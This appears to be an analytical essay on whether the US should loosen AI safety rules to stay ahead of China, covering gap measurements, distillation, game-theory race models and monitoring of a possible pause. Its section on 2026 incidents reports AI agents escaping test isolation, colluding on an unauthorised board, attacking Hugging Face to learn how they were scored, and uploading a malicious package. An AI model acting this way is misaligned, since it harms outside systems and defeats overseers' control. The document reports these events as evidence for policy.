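In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission at first said there would be no pause, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law. In 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

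The Commission's most specific reason for delay was that the technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. A small company would have had to guess what the law required, or pay consultants to guess, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. These problems justify a delay regardless of one's view of the race with China.

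In a 2024 report on competitiveness for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, cited a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies named regulation as an obstacle to investment. The survey covered all kinds of regulation. In 2025 Draghi called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules and cited an estimate that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20%. That estimate is better evidence of a burden because it measures a cost, but it concerns a different law. Neither figure shows that any company had left or would leave because of the AI Act, and the high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone.

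The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as planned.

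## How long a lead over China lasts

A 90-day hold on new models would use up half of a six-month American lead but an eighth of a two-year one, so how much a strict safety rule would affect the race depends on how far ahead American developers are. The case for loosening rules also depends on whether any lead gained that way would last. In solar panels and batteries, an early lead lasted because it brought orders, which brought experience. AI models are much easier to copy. Since 2023, American developers have stayed months ahead of Chinese ones without widening the gap.

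### Three ways to measure the gap

One way to measure the lead is to compare the dates on which American and Chinese models reach the same score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, every leading model since 2023 is American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

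Models improve in jumps, so two models rarely have the same score. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137, released four months earlier) and o1 (143, released one month earlier). R1 was therefore one to four months behind, depending on which model counts as its match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and compare the lines. Fitting lines doesn't correct for developers training on public test questions, which can make a model look stronger than it is.

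A second method uses votes from the website Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. Abiri cites these scores as evidence that leads in AI vanish quickly. The top American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. On a chess-style scale, if the Chinese model scored 1,300 each time, users would prefer the American answer about 67% of the time with the 2024 gap and 53% with the 2025 gap.

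When two models nearly tie in votes, ordinary users can hardly tell them apart. Many of the users' questions are easy enough for both, and voters also reward a pleasant style, so the votes don't reliably measure which model can finish a day's programming work.

Percentages are also hard to compare across rankings. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June and called that a record low. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, also as a record low. These figures cannot all describe the same quantity, and none of them converts directly into months.

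A third method is government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used questions that developers could not have trained on. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

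Government tests can be narrow, however. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 only for hacking ability, reporting the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers had limited access to the model and based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark. The gap in hacking was clearly large, but the tests did not cover mathematics or ordinary programming.

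All three methods mostly compare models that companies have released. If an American developer holds a model back for safety reasons, its measured lead shrinks even when its research continues at full speed.

### The estimates for 2026

The best open-weight models now tend to be Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is a rough measure of the US lead over China. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. A Mozilla report found a similar gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

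| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese models and American ones | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models and closed ones | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight models and closed ones, at hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
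| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and American ones | 4 months |

The British institute had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have gained ground at hacking. It also found that these models lagged somewhat further behind on extended attacks than on short tasks.

Converting a lead from points into months adds uncertainty because the result depends on the assumed pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) equals about four months. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, which implies a pace of about 24 points a year. At that pace, the gap equals two and a half months. If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can grow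 in capability.

The gap between US and Chinese models hasn't shrunk steadily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch's chart that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Ahmed's news analysis *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States enforces export controls and cracks down on distillation.

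A lead of four to nine months is short, but American developers have held one for more than three years by replacing their best models before rivals could pass them. Abiri is right that no single model stays ahead for long. A company that skipped a safety test in early 2024 would have released a model a month sooner, but Chinese developers matched models of that generation by 2025. That month would matter today only if it had also brought forward every later model.

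### How capability spreads

Much of the knowledge needed to build AI models is public, because developers publish papers that their rivals read. Chinese companies now contribute a good deal of this research, so American developers learn from them too. Open-weight releases also spread the models themselves. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers quickly built a family of models from it.

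Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Abiri cites an estimate that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and some have returned or may return. Trade secret law can stop an engineer from handing over a file, but it doesn't cover her general skill.

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's breakdown is more than 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and about 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, and nobody has independently checked the counts.

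The volume of distillation does not track success very closely. DeepSeek, which nearly closed the gap in January 2025, had by far the smallest volume, although the counts cover different periods and DeepSeek may have used other American models. SCSP accepts that some Chinese gains come from genuine engineering and that benchmark scores can't separate these from gains due to distillation. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese technical papers.

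Theft could spread capability even faster. Intruders obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that stolen model weights or algorithms could erase most of the American lead over China overnight, and that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government.

Even without copying, a follower pays less than the leader did. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from about $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later, as chips and methods improved. Scarce chips have also pushed Chinese developers to save computing power. In testimony to Congress, Chan cited Moonshot AI, which designed one Kimi model to run with its numbers stored in a very compact form.

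### What this does to the solar and drone comparison

Factories are much harder to copy than open-weight AI models. Someone who downloads such a model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Northvolt could buy the machines for making battery cells, but its engineers never learned to produce enough good cells. A competitor can easily take a DJI drone apart and still lack Shenzhen's suppliers.

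AI developers can catch up more easily than solar manufacturers could, which weakens the warning that AI will leave the United States as solar manufacturing did. In solar, a late starter that lost its customers also lost its chance to learn. An AI developer that falls a few months behind can study the leader's model, hire some of its staff and spend less to catch up. Chinese developers can also copy what a U.S. developer gains by dropping safety rules, so a lead gained that way is unlikely to compound.

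Supporters of looser rules can cite the same evidence for their side, because a lead of only a few months is easy to lose. DJI could have absorbed a three-month delay in 2015, when it already dominated the consumer drone market. The same delay would cut an American AI developer's four-month lead to one month.

Some advantages in AI also build up much as they do in manufacturing. Data centres are expensive and stay where they are, and chip supply depends on a few factories. Customers who have built their software around one company's model must pay to switch. A country could therefore match the best models within months and still take years to catch up in computing power or customers. The solar comparison fits those areas better than it fits the models.

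### Whether a slower America would slow China

In September 2026, after Trump rejected calls for tighter regulation, some of his critics argued that China's progress in AI depends on America's. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares the relationship to a speedboat towing a water skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who says China relies on distillation because it is short of compute.

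Chinese commentators reject the idea that the US can hold China back. The technology analyst Ma Jihua said that China's progress "will not be constrained by the US" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Ma spoke to a state newspaper and gave no figures, but Brookings' point about genuine innovation partly supports him. Leavy expects China to gain from an American slowdown.

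tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, put the problem well. They ask what the gap would become if American developers slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown, from its own chips, talent and data, and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models.

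A simple model shows how much this matters. Measure capability in months of American progress at today's pace. Each month the gap changes by

change in gap = u − h − c · G

where u is the American pace (1 today), h is the pace that Chinese developers could keep up alone, G is the gap, and c is the share of the gap that they close each month by copying. If the gap has settled at seven months, then c = (1 − h) ÷ 7. The table shows what happens if American developers slow down and stay slow.

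| Share of its current pace that China could keep up alone | United States slows by a quarter | United States slows by half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lead settles at 6.4 months | Lead settles at 5.3 months |
| 50% | Lead settles at 4.7 months | Lead shrinks towards zero |
| 80% | China draws level after about 56 months | China draws level after about 18 months |
| 100% | China draws level after 28 months | China draws level after 14 months |

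The speedboat comparison fairly describes the first row. In the last row, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, as Amodei's critics assume. The true share is probably in between. Chinese developers have never taken the lead on Epoch's index, which is consistent with some dependence on the leader, but the gap in points tripled during 2025, so they do not simply move at the leader's speed. Nobody has measured the share, and there has been no long American slowdown to test it. The model also leaves out any further speed-up from AI that helps build AI.

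Loosening rules has little effect in the same model. In the 50% row, a 2% faster American pace would lengthen the seven-month lead by about four days. Halving the rate at which Chinese developers copy would double the lead to 14 months. That is within the 12–24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by stopping chip smuggling and distillation, though Anthropic would profit from both measures. A crackdown would also weaken the speedboat argument, because developers who could no longer copy would have to rely on their own work, which an American slowdown would not affect.

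The United States might also regain a lost lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, it would gain nine months on its rival every ten months. But American developers already have this advantage and the gap has stayed at a few months, so copying by Chinese developers may cancel much of the advantage.

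A lead of this size allows some delay. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60–90 days before a company may use a stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than even a four-month lead. Lifland wants a slowdown lasting many years and thinks that would probably require an agreement with China.

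In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about the two countries. His view is about what Chinese leaders want, while the speedboat argument is about what Chinese developers can do, so either could be right without the other.

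### China's own rules

China adopted a major set of AI rules in 2021. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

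Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. Chinese media attributed the delay of nearly six months to new rules, which the government did not publish even in draft until April. Baidu therefore spent part of that time waiting for rules that didn't yet exist, much as American drone businesses had.

Registration has since become routine. Lawfare reports that more than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025, or about 25 a month. Products must display their registration numbers, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

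Until recently, these rules put little pressure on companies to test for dangerous abilities. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to attempt hacking tasks, its safeguards did not stop it.

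In September 2026 Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly covers the risk of losing control of AI. The framework is policy guidance, but officials have also announced plans for legislation on AI's whole life cycle. Tencent's 81-page account of its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include tests by independent evaluators. Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

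### Whether China is gaining despite its rules

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap since 2023 even though the Chinese government reviewed their products before release. This is good evidence against the claim that any pre-release review makes a country lose the race. Lawfare draws the same conclusion, and adds that Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a country that put the race above everything else would not do.

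China's gains are weak evidence that rules don't slow AI development. Unlike the leaders, Chinese developers can copy more advanced models, so they might have caught up as fast, or faster, without any rules. Reviews may also account for part of the measured lag. If a review delays each release by a month, a model that is really six months behind appears seven months behind.

China's rules also differ from those in dispute in the United States. Chinese reviewers have mainly checked whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers, which takes much less time than testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. They don't restrict research, so a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. American lawmakers can therefore learn more from China's experience about a short hold on release than about a limit on research. If the planned legislation requires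 Chinese companies to test for dangerous abilities, and they still keep pace, China will be a much closer comparison for laws like SB 53.

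## Whether a lead gained by dropping safety rules is worth its risks

A safety rule can cost a country some of its lead and still be worth keeping. That depends on how much the lost time matters and how much harm the rule prevents. Loosening the rule pays only if

p · V > d · H

where p is the chance that the rule loses the lead, V is the value of the lead, d is the fall in the chance of disaster due to the rule, and H is the harm of the disaster. Only the rule's own contribution counts towards p. If China has a 30% chance of taking the lead without the rule and a 32% chance with it, p is 2%.

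### Two sets of numbers

Suppose American developers are four months ahead and a law would delay them by a month. The figures below are invented. V is 100 in both columns because only the ratio of H to V affects the result.

| Input | Someone who would drop the rule | Someone who would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the rule loses the lead | 25% | 2% |
| V, value of the lead | 100 | 100 |
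| d, fall in the chance of disaster | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| H, harm of the disaster | 500 | 1,000 |
| p · V | 25 | 2 |
| d · H | 2.5 | 20 |

The person who would drop the rule thinks losing a quarter of the lead means a 25% chance of losing all of it, while the one who would keep it expects the delay to slow Chinese developers too, because they copy American models.

If these two people swapped their values for p, each would change sides. With p at 2%, the left column favours keeping the rule (2 against 2.5), and with p at 25%, the right column favours dropping it (25 against 20). Swapping only d or only H changes neither result. But p determines the result here only because they disagree about it by a factor of 12, compared with 4 for d and 2 for H. Real disagreements about H can be far wider. Even with the other numbers in the left column, the rule is worth keeping if a disaster would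 be more than 50 times as bad as losing the lead, and anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction may well believe it would be.

The laws now in force are, on almost any view, unlikely to lose the United States its lead. Scott Alexander's estimate of a 1% burden implies a delay of two or three days, or about 2% of a four-month lead. If the chance of losing the lead rises in proportion to the delay, that chance is about 2%. If a disaster would do five times as much harm as keeping the lead would do good, such a law is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. A year-long American slowdown would use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. If that made losing the lead certain, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of disaster by at least 20 points to be worthwhile.

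The inequality leaves out the everyday harm a rule prevents, such as fraud, which is a reason to keep the rule. It also has to cover disasters anywhere in the world, because a rule that let a careless rival take the lead in AI could lower the risk from American models while raising the total risk, making d negative.

### Why racing developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain why a race could make developers less careful, even though a disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal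 to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is close to Trump's "whoever wins AI wins".

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s · e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

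s · e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e · n), up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To win, the team behind must set its safety Δ below the leader's level s, which is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

The leader therefore has more room for safety when its lead is longer and its rival is less hostile. This supports Amodei's view that the lead should limit any slowdown, and it is a reason to want a lead.

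The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, which means dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

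More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of where they stand also makes a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is weak or close behind has more reason to take risks than one that doesn't know its position. People seem to behave somewhat similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

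Armstrong and his co-authors did not include a regulator in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, meaning that neither team gains anything from the other's success. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If a law requires only the leader to reach 0.5, the rival can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. It does so, and the risk rises to about 80%. If the law bound both teams at 0.5, the risk would fall to 50%. Supporters of looser rules are right that a strict rule that binds only one side of a hostile race can backfire.

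### When regulation does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when a rule improves on what developers would do without it. Developers in the model advance in steps towards a large final prize and earn a little at each step. A careful developer pays a cost at every step. A careless one moves s times as fast but has a chance r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

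If the prize is large and close, the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Two careful developers split the prize. Two careless ones split it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Both are better off being careful when

r > 1 − 1/s

Care does not necessarily spread, though, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Leaving speed and setbacks aside, carelessness earns three times as much on average: a whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, compared with half and nothing. Care therefore spreads without regulation only when

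r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers cut corners even though all would be better off being careful, so a rule helps. Above 78% they are careful anyway. Below 33% a rule does harm, because everyone gains more from speed than they lose from setbacks. When the prize is distant, careful behaviour is common without a rule, and at fairly low risks close monitoring can make developers more cautious than is good for them.

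How much a rule slows developers therefore matters a great deal. If obeying it slows a developer by 2%, the lower threshold is only 2%. If it halves the developer's speed, the threshold is 50%. The model supports testing and reporting laws more strongly than a strict speed limit.

But Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses. They found that the main results hold when developers share a setback, but a setback can also harm people outside the race. If that additional harm is k times the value of the prize, the lower threshold becomes (s − 1)/(s + k). With s at 1.5 and k at 10, the threshold falls from 33% to about 4%.

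Armstrong and colleagues similarly assume that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success. They also assume that teams choose their safety level only once, that a single winner takes everything, and that precautions always slow a team down. Neither model allows a follower to copy the leader, as Chinese developers do. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the possibility that unsafe behaviour lengthens the race, for example by damaging public trust.

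### Newer models of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys. If the harm is great enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. In some cases where it is smaller, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear. The researchers think there is limited room for a joint pause now, although they expect it to grow. Two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

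Information can also make a race safer when developers can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, both slow down out of self-interest when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Frontier developers release AI models every few months and watch each other closely, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits their situation better, and it gives a reason to require reports on AI models that companies use internally.

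How long a lead lasts also depends on how much the follower copies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy. Gan's starting figures, which include a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single country develops AI at full speed, are assumptions, so only the comparisons between policies are useful.

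| Policy of the leading country while the other races | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% |
| Using only older models for research | 87% |
| 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
| 12-month pause that continues safety research | 29% |

The ceiling and the ban on using new models for research make things worse because they slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and let the follower catch up then. Spreading the delay over the whole period, or pausing early, works much better. These results also assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower's own project remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

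Competition among American companies adds to the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival labs that cover the same stretch in 18 months, while a common rule that suited them jointly would extend this to 69 months. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. The White House accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in this model. Yet a foreign follower would overtake labs moving at the 69-month pace after about 14 months. The pace that is best for American labs among themselves can therefore be too slow to keep them ahead of China.

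### The incidents of 2026

The models take the chance of disaster as given, but the events of 2026 are some evidence of how large it is. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

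Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

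These incidents make it hard to argue that the chance of losing control of an AI system is negligible. They provide much less evidence about H, since the damage was small, or about d. California's SB 53 was already in force but sets no standard for containing a test, and it did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The intrusions happened during the kind of test that safety rules encourage, so requiring developers to test for hacking ability could add to the danger unless they must also contain the test. Complying with a containment rule would take a developer little time.

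On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. The findings are evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous in the wrong hands. They also show the value of a lead, because the first country to find a weakness can start replacing the cryptography before others exploit it. But the two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a rival a few months behind may soon do so as well. The value of the lead depends on how defenders use that time.

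### Whether strong models are the best defence

Supporters of looser rules reply that the best protection against dangerous AI is better AI in friendly hands. They argue that a strong American model can find flaws in hospital software before attackers exploit them with a Chinese or criminal model, and that a rule delaying the American model leaves the hospital exposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader version of this argument in 2024, saying that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment.

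Defenders need good models, which is a strong argument against a long ban on release that also applies to them. A regulator could avoid most of the harm to defenders by giving hospitals, banks and software maintainers access during the ban. The argument is weak against testing and containment, since a model that reaches defenders three days later protects them almost as well. An American model with poor safeguards also helps attackers. Abiri warns that without oversight, frontier models could guide even modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon.

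Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the government eventually uses its lead to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built superintelligence, and warn that an American monopoly on it could empower a dictator at home. A government that treats every delay as a defeat would never find the right moment to slow down. The accord and the talks with Beijing show that Washington will accept some safety measures, but neither has yet slowed anyone down.

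### Other ways to protect a lead

Policymakers should also compare loosening a safety rule with other ways to get the same lead. If a subsidy or better security can recover the few days lost to a testing law, the country can keep the law without giving up the lead. The table gives a judgement, based on each industry's history, of what seven policies would have done for American or European makers.

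| Policy | Solar panels | Batteries and minerals | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Brought assembly back after 2022, other steps slowly | Built factories, but A123 lacked customers | Might have carried one maker to larger volumes |
| Faster building permits | Some months off a cell factory | Mountain Pass stayed shut for years after its 2004 permit | Almost nothing |
| Government purchasing | Small beside German demand | Orders that A123 needed in 2012 | Early sales for makers of professional drones |
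| Export controls | A delay, until China made its own machines | Little, unless Japan and South Korea joined | Little, since China already made the parts |
| Security against theft | Little, since factories could buy the know-how with the machines | Little, since much of the chemistry was public | Little, since DJI developed its own products |
| Conditions on market access | Kept some orders at home, at higher prices | A large effect, as China's list of approved makers had | Sheltered domestic makers at buyers' expense |
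| Agreement with China | Little, judging by the EU's attempt | Might have ended China's list sooner | No obvious subject |

Policies that created customers would have helped most. If Germany had required some of its subsidised panels to come from European factories, more production would have stayed in Europe, though Germans would have got less solar power for the money. The EU instead reached an agreement in 2013 that set a minimum price for Chinese panels, but the German maker SolarWorld still filed for insolvency in 2017. American prosecutors have accused Chinese military hackers of stealing files from SolarWorld in 2012, but Chinese firms already led the industry by then.

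AI needs a different mix of government support. The largest developers can raise money, so subsidies matter more for chip factories than for models. Faster permits would help mainly with electricity supply. Government purchasing could make safety profitable, because careful developers would have an advantage in winning contracts if federal agencies bought only models that had passed outside tests.

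Export controls and security against theft are more useful in AI than they would have been in solar panels, because China depends on foreign chipmaking tools and copies American models. In Gan's example, if the follower's own research speed falls by a quarter, a stand-in for limits on hardware, it needs 13.5 months instead of 12 to catch a paused leader. If the rate at which it copies falls by half, it needs 14.9 months. That second cut is twice as large, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. But security doesn't cost American companies chip sales, and it keeps dangerous models away from criminals as well as from Beijing.

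OpenAI complains that state laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Congress could answer this complaint by requiring the same tests of any model sold in the United States. This would work well for paid services and government contractors, but not for models that people download anonymously, and it would not help American sales in other countries.

An agreement with China is the only one of these policies that could slow both sides. In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). None of this limits what either country may build,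 so it doesn't affect who leads. But a quick warning could stop an escaped AI agent from spreading, or keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can cooperate this narrowly without trusting China or slowing its own developers.

A pause on both sides would need much more, because each country would have to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. In Gan's example, that becomes harder every month, since both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a cheating country could use them to advance faster. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either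 side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to about 32 months. A one-year pause would fit within the 19-month limit, but a two-year pause, the longer of the delays Amodei mentions, would need the cheaper monitoring. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need far cheaper monitoring still, or other safeguards.
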